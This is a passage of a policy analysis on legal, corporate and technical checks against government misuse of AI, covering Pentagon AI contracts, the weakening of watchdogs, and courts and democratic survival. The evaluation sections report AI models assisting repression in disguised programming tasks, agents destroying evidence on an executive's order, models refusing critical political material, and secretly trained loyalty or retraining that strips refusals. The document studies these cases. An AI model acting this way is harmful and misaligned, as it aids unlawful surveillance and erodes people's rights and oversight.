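Constantin is right about the AI Act, but Anthropic relied on procurement law, administrative law and the First Amendment rather than AI regulation. Europe has rough equivalents of all three. A 2009 EU directive on defence procurement lets a government exclude a supplier that it finds too unreliable for its security, even on secret evidence. It also requires member states to offer suppliers a legal review that can suspend the award of a contract. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' speech, though less strongly than American courts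 do.

Sweden has already had a similar case. In October 2020 its telecoms regulator barred equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from new 5G networks, on the advice of the security service and the armed forces. Huawei sued, but an administrative court upheld the ban in June 2021 and an appeal court agreed a year later. Huawei had a weaker case than Anthropic because Sweden regards China as a threat. Still, a European government can blacklist a technology supplier, and European judges may defer to security officials as readily as Katsas and Rao did.

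Europe may differ from the United States mainly in that no single government is a dominant customer. A developer that France blacklisted could still sell to Germany, and no European defence minister could cut it off from most of the continent's big companies. But in 2023 France widened its government's power to requisition goods and services, so a French developer could face something like the US Defense Production Act.

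### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Most large US agencies have an inspector general, an internal official who investigates waste and abuse and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general can usually read secret files without proving that anyone suffered harm, so they can check things that courts miss. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The secret surveillance court had approved all four applications. Inspectors general can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to stop.

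On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In October 2025 the White House also withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and several of their websites went offline.

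Inspectors general can still do useful work. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. A Republican and a Democratic senator had asked for the inquiry in March. The inspector general's office could also investigate whether the Pentagon uses AI to monitor Americans if a committee asked, though the law lets the secretary stop some of its investigations on national security grounds, provided he tells Congress.

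The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews government counterterrorism surveillance. In January 2014 it concluded that the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis, although the secret surveillance court had approved it repeatedly. Congress ended the programme the next year. The board gave legislators a public finding from people who had read the classified files, though it did not order the change.

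Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members on 27 January 2025, after they refused to resign. This left one Republican, two short of the three-member quorum the board needs to act formally. Without a quorum, its staff can finish existing projects and advise agencies, but the board cannot open new investigations or issue official reports. Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. The statute gives members six-year terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them. Judge Reggie Walton inferred a limit in May 2025, reasoning that the board could not oversee the president's agencies if he could dismiss its members at will. The appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order on 1 July, and neither man appears to have regained his seat.

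The president's side has a reasonable constitutional argument that officials who use executive power should answer to someone voters elected, which an independent watchdog does not. But the board only investigates and advises, so its independence takes little power from the president. The United States also faces some foreign pressure to keep the board working, because the European Commission relied partly on it in its 2023 decision to let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. An EU court upheld that decision in September 2025, but judged it on the facts of 2023, before the dismissals.

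### Who can remove each check

| Check | Who can remove or disable it | How quickly | Where it needs a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in a US statute | Congress with the president, or two thirds of both chambers | Usually months | To stop violations, if anyone has standing |
| Congressional investigations | Voters, by changing the majority | At the next election, every two years | When officials defy a subpoena |
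| State laws on AI developers | Congress, or a court that finds them invalid | Months to years | To penalise companies |
| A state's refusal to share data | The state itself, though Washington can offer or withhold grants | Months | When Washington sues or ties grants to sharing |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions together, not one government | A year or more | When a government ignores the Act |
| Inspectors general | The president | 30 days by law, one evening in 2025 | To recover the post |
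| Privacy board | The president | One day in 2025 | To recover the seat |

The watchdogs with the best access to secret programmes are the easiest for a president to remove. State governments are much harder to remove, but they see almost nothing of what federal agencies do with AI. Congress is secure from removal and has the right to demand secret information, so a committee majority willing to use its budget power is probably the strongest of these checks. But the president's party often holds that majority, as it did throughout 2025 and 2026.

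## Refusal by companies, employees and AI models

The companies and engineers who build an AI system can refuse to take part in programmes that Congress, the states and the watchdogs try to restrain from outside. A developer can also train the system itself to turn down unlawful requests. Nobody needs a judge's permission to refuse, which makes refusal attractive where courts are weak. But a government that is refused can look for another supplier, engineer or model.

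### What other developers agreed with the Pentagon

Anthropic and three other companies signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025. The others, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each signed for up to $200 million and promised prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Hegseth therefore had alternatives when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. He told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

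OpenAI reached a deal for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic, and published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the deal rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract wording was narrower than that list, because it barred the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen this limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing.

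After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, negotiated stricter terms within days, The Intercept (2026) reported. The additions of 2 March prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. These terms address much of Amodei's concern about surveillance, and the Pentagon's acceptance of them makes it harder to believe that such a limit endangers military operations. The word "deliberate" leaves a loophole, because an agency that collects Americans' messages while targeting foreigners could say the collection was not deliberate.

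Google's deal, which The Information reported in late April, gave the company less control. It permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The two sides agreed that the military should not use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Read literally, that wording would allow mass surveillance as long as people oversaw it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

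| | Anthropic, before the blacklisting | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Military uses that Anthropic's policy allowed | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Limit on surveillance of Americans | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on deliberate surveillance | Statement that the system should not do it without human oversight |
| Limit on weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Ban on independent control where law or policy requires a human | Statement that the system should not do it without human oversight |
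| Power over safety filters | None once the Pentagon had the model | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. They include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but not Anthropic (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). In August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform over which the dispute with Anthropic had begun (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By 11 September the department expected to have moved all classified work off Claude by October, a few weeks after its own 180-day deadline (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal disrupted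 the Pentagon's work for about seven months, but the Pentagon still had access to a capable model.

Suppliers keep some bargaining power even when they compete. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority, so the department has a reason to keep several companies willing to work with it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, Hegseth would have had far fewer options. But Google accepted weaker terms two months later, and companies that privately agreed to refuse together might break competition law.

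The public cannot easily compare these deals. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks, the companies' own summaries and a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

### Whether a company can enforce its limits

A ban in a contract works only if the company can discover a breach. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes it decline some requests, filters that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, a monitor only gave each prompt a risk score. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore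 described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to build profiles of American protesters, Claude might have declined because of its training. If it had complied, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but on a system Anthropic could not read. Anthropic would then have had a good claim for breach of contract but no way to learn of the breach.

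Asking questions was risky too. An Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael's memorandum cited this as a sign that the company was hostile, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or reliability.

OpenAI says it can enforce its limits better because its models run only in the cloud. It runs and updates its own filters there, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. This gives the company an advantage over relying on a contract alone, since it can see some of what happens and can block it. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the work, dismissed such safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He had a motive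 to criticize them, but they do have limits. A filter checking a request to match names against phone records may lack the information to determine whether the names belong to Americans or whether a judge has approved the search. Cleared staff who do have that information usually cannot share it with the public.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract. After what happened to Anthropic, it would have to expect retaliation.

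Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon had also sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", based on a document it released to The Intercept. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI's account may well be right, but if the government's lawyer was unsure which text was in force, a court or a committee would struggle to hold either side to the contract.

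### What employees have achieved

According to NeuronFeed, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and adopting principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

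In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees published a protest against classified military work, and within hours The Information reported that the company had signed a deal to do it. In 2018, when Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, roughly one in twenty signed the protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The parent company now has more than twice as many employees, and fewer than one in 300 signed the 2026 protest. The smaller share only partly explains why the protest didn't stop the deal. Maven was a small contract, while by 2026 Google was competing for a large government market, and the Pentagon had just shown that it would punish a company that refused.

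Employees may have more influence before a company commits itself. Tom's Hardware reported that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. But leaving a contest is much easier than breaking a contract, and Google signed its classified deal two months later.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, although their own employers stood to gain the work Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists their brief under 13 March. The Washington judges accepted the brief and later ruled against Anthropic. It is impossible to say whether the brief influenced anyone, but it did not stop Google from accepting weaker limits about six weeks after the brief.

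### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who cannot change a contract may still be able to report an unlawful use of a model, and American law protects some of these reports. One statute bars defence contractors from punishing an employee for disclosing a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, an abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety. To be protected, the employee must report to a recipient on the statute's list, which includes members of Congress, inspectors general, courts and the company's own investigators, but not the press. Separate rules cover contractors of the intelligence agencies.

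Anyone who gives classified information to a journalist risks prosecution, even if the programme turns out to be illegal. A whistleblower may also lose their security clearance, and courts are reluctant to review that decision. A defence contractor's employee who suffers reprisals must first complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. Trump dismissed the holder of that post in January 2025.

Congress does not appear to have passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI workers, although Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of such risks. An engineer who saw a model being used for mass surveillance could not rely on the law unless the surveillance was unlawful and threatened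 harm on the scale the law requires. Whistleblower laws have the same weakness as the "all lawful uses" clause. They mostly protect people who report violations, so an employee may not be able to safely report a use that no statute forbids.

### How AI could remove a ruler's need for people

A leader who wants to rule unlawfully has always needed many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order and clerks can leak it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence, because AI systems that did these people's work could be loyal to one person. The paper adds that somebody at a developer or in government could secretly train such loyalty into a widely used system, or could keep the most powerful systems for a small group.

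Suppose an unlawful surveillance programme needs 100 officials, and each has a 3% chance of refusing or telling someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is about 5%. If AI agents that never refuse replace 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five go along is about 86%. These figures are only illustrative because real people influence one another, but even a small chance of refusal per person can add up to a strong check when a programme needs many people.

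The argument is stronger for surveillance than for an armed seizure of power. AI can already read messages and sort files, which is most of what a secret police force does. Occupying a capital still takes soldiers, or robots that no army yet has in sufficient numbers. A ruler would also need engineers to keep the systems running, though far fewer of them. Opponents could also use AI, for instance to find evidence of a plot, but they would need access to systems nearly as good as the government's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several institutions to share access to the most capable systems.

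### Law-following AI

If AI takes over officials' work, it could also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should require AI agents, especially in government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. By AI agents they mean systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They call agents that would not refuse "AI henchmen".

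Their case rests partly on deterrence. A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit, and neither threat works on software. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner could sue the warden, because federal civil rights law allows suits against a "person", but could not sue an AI agent that ran the prison and did the same thing. The state might be immune, and the medical staff would have believed the note, so the prisoner might not get damages from anyone.

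O'Keefe and colleagues would start with core constitutional and criminal law rather than have agents enforce every parking rule. They suggest that governments should deploy only agents that have demonstrably learned to comply with the law. Courts could cancel orders from other agents, and Congress could require government agents to run on chips that accept only certified agents.

The harder problem is how an agent should decide what is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach a conclusion that no lawyer would accept and act on it thousands of times. It could instead predict how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they apply a state's law and have to guess how that state's highest court would rule. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so an agent should not treat an act as lawful because it expects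 a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon.

Predicting how courts would rule gives an AI agent little guidance on the many legal limits on the executive that courts never get to apply, because nobody has standing to sue or the facts are secret. The Justice Department usually decides such questions, and its interpretations bind the rest of the executive branch. But an agent that always accepted them would be a poor check. An agent that followed the department's advice on the deportation flights of March 2025 would have handed the men over, while one that tried to predict Judge Boasberg's view would have had good reason to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law could require agents to reject a president's interpretation without intruding on the president's powers.

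A sensible rule for unclear cases would be for the agent to pause, explain the problem to a human lawyer, and continue only if a named official approves in writing. The official could then face the consequences, which would restore some of the deterrence lost by using an AI warden. A benefits office can wait a day for an answer, but a pilot under fire cannot, so military agents would probably need clear rules in advance. An agent that wrongly refuses can usually do the task later, but wrongly complying may contribute to an arrest or a death.

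Linking AI agents to court rulings would also make judges much more powerful. If every government agent followed the latest ruling, one trial judge could change how all of them behave at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of trial judges should hear such disputes first. That would limit the influence of an eccentric judge, but it would do little against a government that had appointed most of the judges. The judges' added power would make courts more tempting to capture.

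Even an agent that follows the law perfectly will allow whatever the law doesn't forbid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. For example, one officer can read a few dozen strangers' public posts a day, while an AI system could read everybody's. Amodei's objection to the Pentagon's clause also applies to an agent whose only limit is the law.

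### Whether today's models refuse

The most direct published test is *The Dictatorship Eval* by Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford. In March 2026 he gave five leading AI models 138 requests that would help a government or company gain undue control over people, such as building a surveillance system or targeting critics. The requests covered six levels of difficulty, from blunt ones to innocent-looking programming tasks inside an openly repressive project. Other AI models scored the answers from one to five, and a score of four or more counted as resistance.

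Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 about half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 just over a fifth. Grok helped design a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". But all five models complied with almost all of the programming tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

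The programming result matters more for government use, because officials rarely describe a project as repression. They ask an engineer to add a field to a table, as someone at the Dutch benefits office must have done for nationality. A model that sees only one task may not notice what the table is for, as a human engineer eventually might.

Newer models may do better. In a later round of Hall's test, which covered 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. The requests all served authoritarian ends, so the 91% figure cannot show whether, as the blog argues, the training that makes a model refuse a dictator also makes it less useful. A fair test of usefulness would need legitimate government requests that sound similar. Officials can also reword a refused request, so they may fail less than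 91% of the time. If each of ten attempts had an independent 9% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 61% of the time.

Other tests cover related behaviour:

- *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put AI agents in a fictional company whose chief executive told them to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. Most models complied in most of their ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, told the executive that the instruction was illegal or tried to warn somebody.
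- Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *EU-Agent-Bench* around harmless requests that an agent could carry out by breaking European law. They compare the agent's actions with the legislation, and also measure whether quoting the relevant law in its instructions improves compliance.
- *AuAu* (2026) measured authoritarian tendencies in 17 models. A simple instruction from whoever operates the model greatly increased those tendencies in all but two of them.

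The *AuAu* result is the most troubling for government use, because a government that installs a model also writes its standing instructions. Hall tested the models without such instructions, as an ordinary user would meet them, and says his results do not show what an insider could make a model do. He also had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human scores. No published test seems to have examined how a model inside a government's own system responds when an official with real authority gives it an unlawful order.

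### What developers' own rules ask of models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Its reasoning is similar to that of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Power grabs have needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to refuse, as those people could. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Claude should support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them.

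OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that its models should never facilitate. Neither document guarantees how models will behave, and Hall found that models often broke their developers' stated policies. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An exception is most likely in a version made for government.

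Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is stronger against these principles than against a contract. A buyer can see a contract limit and reject it, but few people could predict how a model will apply a broad idea such as legitimacy. As Hall presents the argument, without context a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from an ordinary city council or a police state, and democracies already have elections and courts to decide which uses are acceptable.

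Law-following AI answers part of this objection, because elected legislatures would then set the limits. A company that trains its model to refuse lawful requests cannot use that defence. However, any supplier may decline work it finds wrong, and a government can buy from another company while the market remains competitive. The objection would be much stronger if one or two companies supplied every government agency. Developers could reasonably compromise by publishing their rules, telling government buyers about every exception, and refusing lawful requests only in extreme cases, such as a request to help cancel an election.

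### Retrained models and captured courts

A government that holds the weights of an open model can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer trained in. Reflection, one of the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon in May, makes open-source AI, according to DW. The developer's choices then protect people only from officials who can't retrain the model, such as a police chief using an ordinary commercial product. That protection still has value, since much everyday abuse comes from lower-level officials. Retraining also takes engineers, who may refuse or disclose the work, and it leaves records that an inspector could find. A law requiring government models to pass an independent test would cover open models too, but only as long as the government obeyed it.

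Court capture causes a different problem, because an agent that predicts court rulings would also copy the judges' failures. In Turkey, it would have learned to treat use of the messaging app ByLock as proof of membership of a terrorist group. In Poland, it would now have to choose between a Supreme Court and a Constitutional Tribunal that reject each other's authority.

Developers could reduce the problem by fixing the legal standard in advance. OpenAI says its contract refers to the law as it stood at signing, which would protect against a later statute or ruling that permitted domestic surveillance. But this would also preserve any mistakes in the law at that date, and no constitution could work well if every supplier followed the law of a different year. A European government could instead have its AI agents predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule, since the government's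 own party cannot pack that court. This would have given the right answer on ByLock and on Hungary's surveillance law, but Americans have no equivalent court.

Current models may also support illegitimate authorities by refusing to help the people who resist them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models decline to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. In the Oversight Board's test, *An Export We Don't Want*, models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14% for countries that do not. If models obeyed the law more strictly, that gap could widen. To avoid this, developers would have to teach models which governments and courts deserve obedience, a far more political choice than the two limits Anthropic wanted in its contract.

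## What the cases share, and what cross-country statistics add

Eighteen disputes in seven countries show where the legal check on governments tends to fail. In the table, "obeyed" refers to the government, and a dash means no ruling required it to do anything.

| Dispute | Was the act public? | Did the challenger have lawyers? | Did a court rule for the challenger? | Obeyed? | What decided the outcome |
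|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blacklisting, US | Yes | Yes | In California, not in Washington | Apparently | The Pentagon replaced Claude |
| Orders against law firms, US | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all four that sued | Mostly | Injunctions for four, deals for nine |
| Deportation flights, US | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | No, though the government disputes this | A prisoner exchange |
| Social Security records, US | Partly | Yes | Yes, in lower courts | Ruling suspended | A Supreme Court emergency order |
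| Yahoo, US | No | Yes, without the full file | Only on its right to sue | – | The court refused a stay |
| Apple, US | Yes | Yes | No ruling | – | The FBI got in another way |
| Apple, UK | No, until a leak | Yes | Only on secrecy | – | American pressure |
| Telegram, Russia | Partly | Yes | Only in Strasbourg | No | The app was hard to block |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | The ruling |
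| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Partly | Some did | From 2019 | Yes | The highest court changed course |
| Glukhin, Russia | No | Yes | Only in Strasbourg | No | Nothing |
| Pegasus, Hungary | No, until a leak | Yes | Only in Strasbourg, on the law | No | An election |
| Budapest Pride, Hungary | Yes | Yes | No | – | The size of the crowd |
| Pegasus, Poland | No, until researchers found it | Yes | No | – | An election |
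| Supreme Court retirements, Poland | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the EU's court | Yes | The ruling |
| ByLock, Turkey | Partly | Yes, under pressure | Only in Strasbourg | No | Nothing for most people |
| Atalay, Turkey | Yes | Yes | Yes, three times | No | Other courts and parliament refused |
| Istanbul Bar, Turkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An acquittal |

Governments acted openly in eight of these disputes, and in six of those a court ruled for the challenger at least once. They hid five of the acts at first, and no court in the country concerned appears to have found any of those five unlawful. Secrecy is probably only part of the reason, because governments hide intelligence work more than other work, and judges defer to them most on intelligence. SyRI was an exception because the judges held the government's secrecy against it.

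Challengers found lawyers in nearly every dispute, which makes finding a lawyer look like less of a problem than it is. People who cannot find one rarely leave a public record, and neither do companies that give in quietly. The nine law firms that settled are known only because Trump announced the deals.

Court capture predicts the results less well than one might expect. Uncaptured courts let the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic and upheld ruinous demands on Dutch parents. Turkish judges, under much heavier pressure, ruled for Atalay and acquitted the leaders of the Istanbul Bar. But the Turkish government could ignore the ruling for Atalay, while the Dutch benefits office followed the highest court once that court changed its position.

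Foreign courts helped when they could cost the government money. Four rulings from the European Court of Human Rights changed little in Russia, Hungary or Turkey. The EU's Court of Justice got judges back to work within months in Poland, which depended on EU funds. A court ruling largely settled five of the eighteen disputes. Most of the others were decided by chance or politics, which a challenger cannot count on.

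### Why rulers obey courts

Courts have no army, so a ruler who obeys them must expect to gain from it or fear the consequences of refusing. The most familiar explanation is fear of a public backlash. Citizens who suspect that their government has broken the rules may each hesitate to protest because they don't know whether others will join them. A ruling gives them all the same signal at the same time. *Legal Institutions and Democratic Survival* (Reenock, Staton and Radean, 2013) takes this idea from the political scientist Barry Weingast and adds that the signal works only if the court is at least somewhat independent, since people learn little from a court that always agrees with the ruler.

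Versteeg suggests that judges may be able to prevent attacks by making sure the wider political system values the courts, but that they have little power to stop an attack once it has started. Americans seem to value their courts. According to Democracy Journal, polls repeatedly find that they think a president should obey the courts, although many also want leaders who will cause some damage to get things done.

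A second explanation is that courts serve as insurance. A party that expects to lose power one day wants independent judges to protect it in opposition, so it tolerates them while it governs. Staton, Reenock and colleagues (2018), in *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?*, compared democracies between 1975 and 2017 and found no very independent courts where one party dominated. The most independent courts were in countries where the largest governing and opposition parties were within about 25 percentage points of each other. The theory may even hold in dictatorships. *The Case for Independent Courts* uses facts that autocratic leaders could observe to estimate each government's risk of losing power, and finds that governments at higher risk had more independent courts.

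Other researchers doubt that the insurance theory holds everywhere. Gibler, Randazzo and Reid, in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, argue that it explains little until a country becomes democratic. *Judges and Politicians* argues that in regimes between democracy and autocracy, competition makes courts less independent, because a weak government needs obedient judges more than a strong one does. Poland fits this argument better than it fits the insurance theory. Law and Justice won only 235 of 460 seats in 2015, so it could easily have lost the next election, but it took control of the Constitutional Tribunal anyway. Fidesz also removed safeguards that could have protected it out of power, and it now faces investigators without them.

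Rulers may also keep courts because courts are useful to them. *Can Courts in Nondemocracies Deter Election Fraud?* lists benefits to authoritarian parties found in earlier research, including the monitoring of officials, the protection of investment and an appearance of legitimacy. A ruler cannot watch every tax inspector, but citizens who can sue a corrupt one will reveal what he is doing.

### How Egypt's rulers used a court and then tamed it

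Egypt is the best-known example of a ruler who kept a court because it was useful. The political scientist Tamir Moustafa describes the case in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007). Gamal Abdel Nasser's government nationalised much of the economy in the 1950s and 1960s and dismissed around 200 judges in 1969. When his successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted foreign investment in the 1970s, investors had good reason to doubt that he would leave their property alone, and he could break any promise to do so. In 1979 he therefore set up the Supreme Constitutional Court, whose judges could strike down laws and had a large say in choosing their new colleagues. Administrative courts also gave the government information about its officials.

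The court ruled for owners whose property the state had taken, as Sadat wanted. But under Hosni Mubarak, who became president in 1981, its rulings on election law led to the dissolution of parliament in 1987 and 1990. In 2000 it required judges to supervise voting throughout the country. The ruling party's official candidates won fewer than half the seats that autumn, although the party regained a large majority when independents joined it.

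Mubarak tolerated this for years partly because the court left his most important powers alone. It upheld the emergency courts, and in 1993 it accepted that he could send civilians to military trials. Opponents of the government could therefore win a case about an election law and still be tried by a military judge.

Late in 2001 Mubarak ended the arrangement without passing a law. He had always had the power to appoint the chief justice, but by custom he chose a senior member of the court. This time he chose Fathi Naguib, a justice ministry official who had helped write some of the laws the court had struck down. Naguib quickly enlarged the bench by about half, and the court caused the government much less trouble after that.

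In Egypt, investors got protection that dissidents did not, because the regime needed the investors. A government that wants a thriving AI industry might do the same, respecting a developer's contracts while preventing judges from reviewing surveillance that uses the developer's models.

### What the statistical studies found

Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, used data on judicial constraints in 163 countries from 1960 to 2000. They found that countries with established independent courts were less likely to move towards authoritarian rule. But newly created courts were associated with more regime collapses, in both democracies and other states. New courts may provoke conflicts that they are too weak to survive, or unstable countries may create more new courts.

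Reenock and colleagues studied how long democracies lasted between 1961 and 2000. One of their two datasets covers 140 periods of democracy, 44 of which ended in breakdown. They used a survival model, which estimates how each factor changes the risk of breakdown over time. Their main measure was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of as cash, which should be higher where people trust the state not to seize it.

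A typical improvement on this measure (one standard deviation) added about ten years to a democracy's expected life in a country with an income of $1,000 per person, and nearly 40 years at $3,000. Below about $770 it had no detectable benefit. A direct measure of judicial independence showed the same pattern.

The 40-year figure is less certain than it looks because it is as long as the whole period studied, so the model is projecting beyond the observed data. None of the democracies in the data broke down at an income above about $8,100 per person. The study therefore offers no direct evidence about countries as rich as the United States or the Netherlands.

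In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) separate whether a democracy starts to decline from whether it survives once decline has started, two questions that earlier studies had mixed. Using scores from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) for 1900 to 2019, they found 96 periods of substantial decline in 64 democratic countries, and 59 of these periods began after 1992. Of the 84 periods that had ended, only 19, or 23%, ended without democracy breaking down.

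Strong judicial constraints were associated with lower risk at both stages. Legislative constraints made no significant difference at either. Countries in decline broke down in about 14% of the years observed. For a country at that average risk, the model's estimate implies that a judicial score 0.2 higher on a 0-to-1 scale would cut the yearly risk to about 7%, though given the statistical uncertainty the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

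The result for legislatures is surprising, since a parliament can cut budgets and remove leaders, which no court can do. But a government that damages democracy often controls its parliament, as Fidesz did, so the average may hide the few parliaments that resisted. A newer comparison of 25 cases, *How Courts Survive Democratic Backsliding* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), supports this reading. In those cases, judicial independence survived only where legislators, protesters and international institutions were ready to defend it.

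### Do courts protect democracy, or does democracy protect courts?

Healthy democracies may keep their courts strong, which alone would produce most of these correlations. Staton and colleagues found that judicial independence rises quickly in the 20 years after a country becomes democratic and keeps rising for another 30 or 40, so it is at least partly a result of democracy.

How researchers measure courts adds to the problem. V-Dem's score for judicial constraints includes whether the executive respects the constitution and obeys rulings. A president who does both is unlikely to destroy democracy, even without the judges' help. Gibler and Randazzo's measure had a similar weakness. According to Reenock and colleagues, it drew partly on one component of a well-known democracy index, and the study then compared it with the index's other components.

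Researchers can reduce the problem but not remove it. Boese and colleagues used the court score from the year before each outcome, so that a breakdown could not lower the score it was compared with. This helps little if a leader deliberately damages the courts one year and the elections the next. Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims.

Reenock and colleagues looked for a cause of strong institutions that modern politics could not have influenced. They used ancient geography, including how many large-seeded wild grasses and large animals suitable for farming a region had. Their results for the banking measure held up in this test. But geography may affect democracy in many other ways, for example through old patterns of landownership, so the test is suggestive at best.

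Formal guarantees of independence offer a cleaner test because researchers can date them exactly. Staton and colleagues matched countries that adopted new constitutional protections for judges, such as life terms or protected salaries, with similar countries that did not. They then compared how independence changed in each group. None of the five protections they studied had a clear effect, but each was adopted only six to 18 times, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, dictatorships also write such guarantees into their constitutions, so the text alone can mean little.

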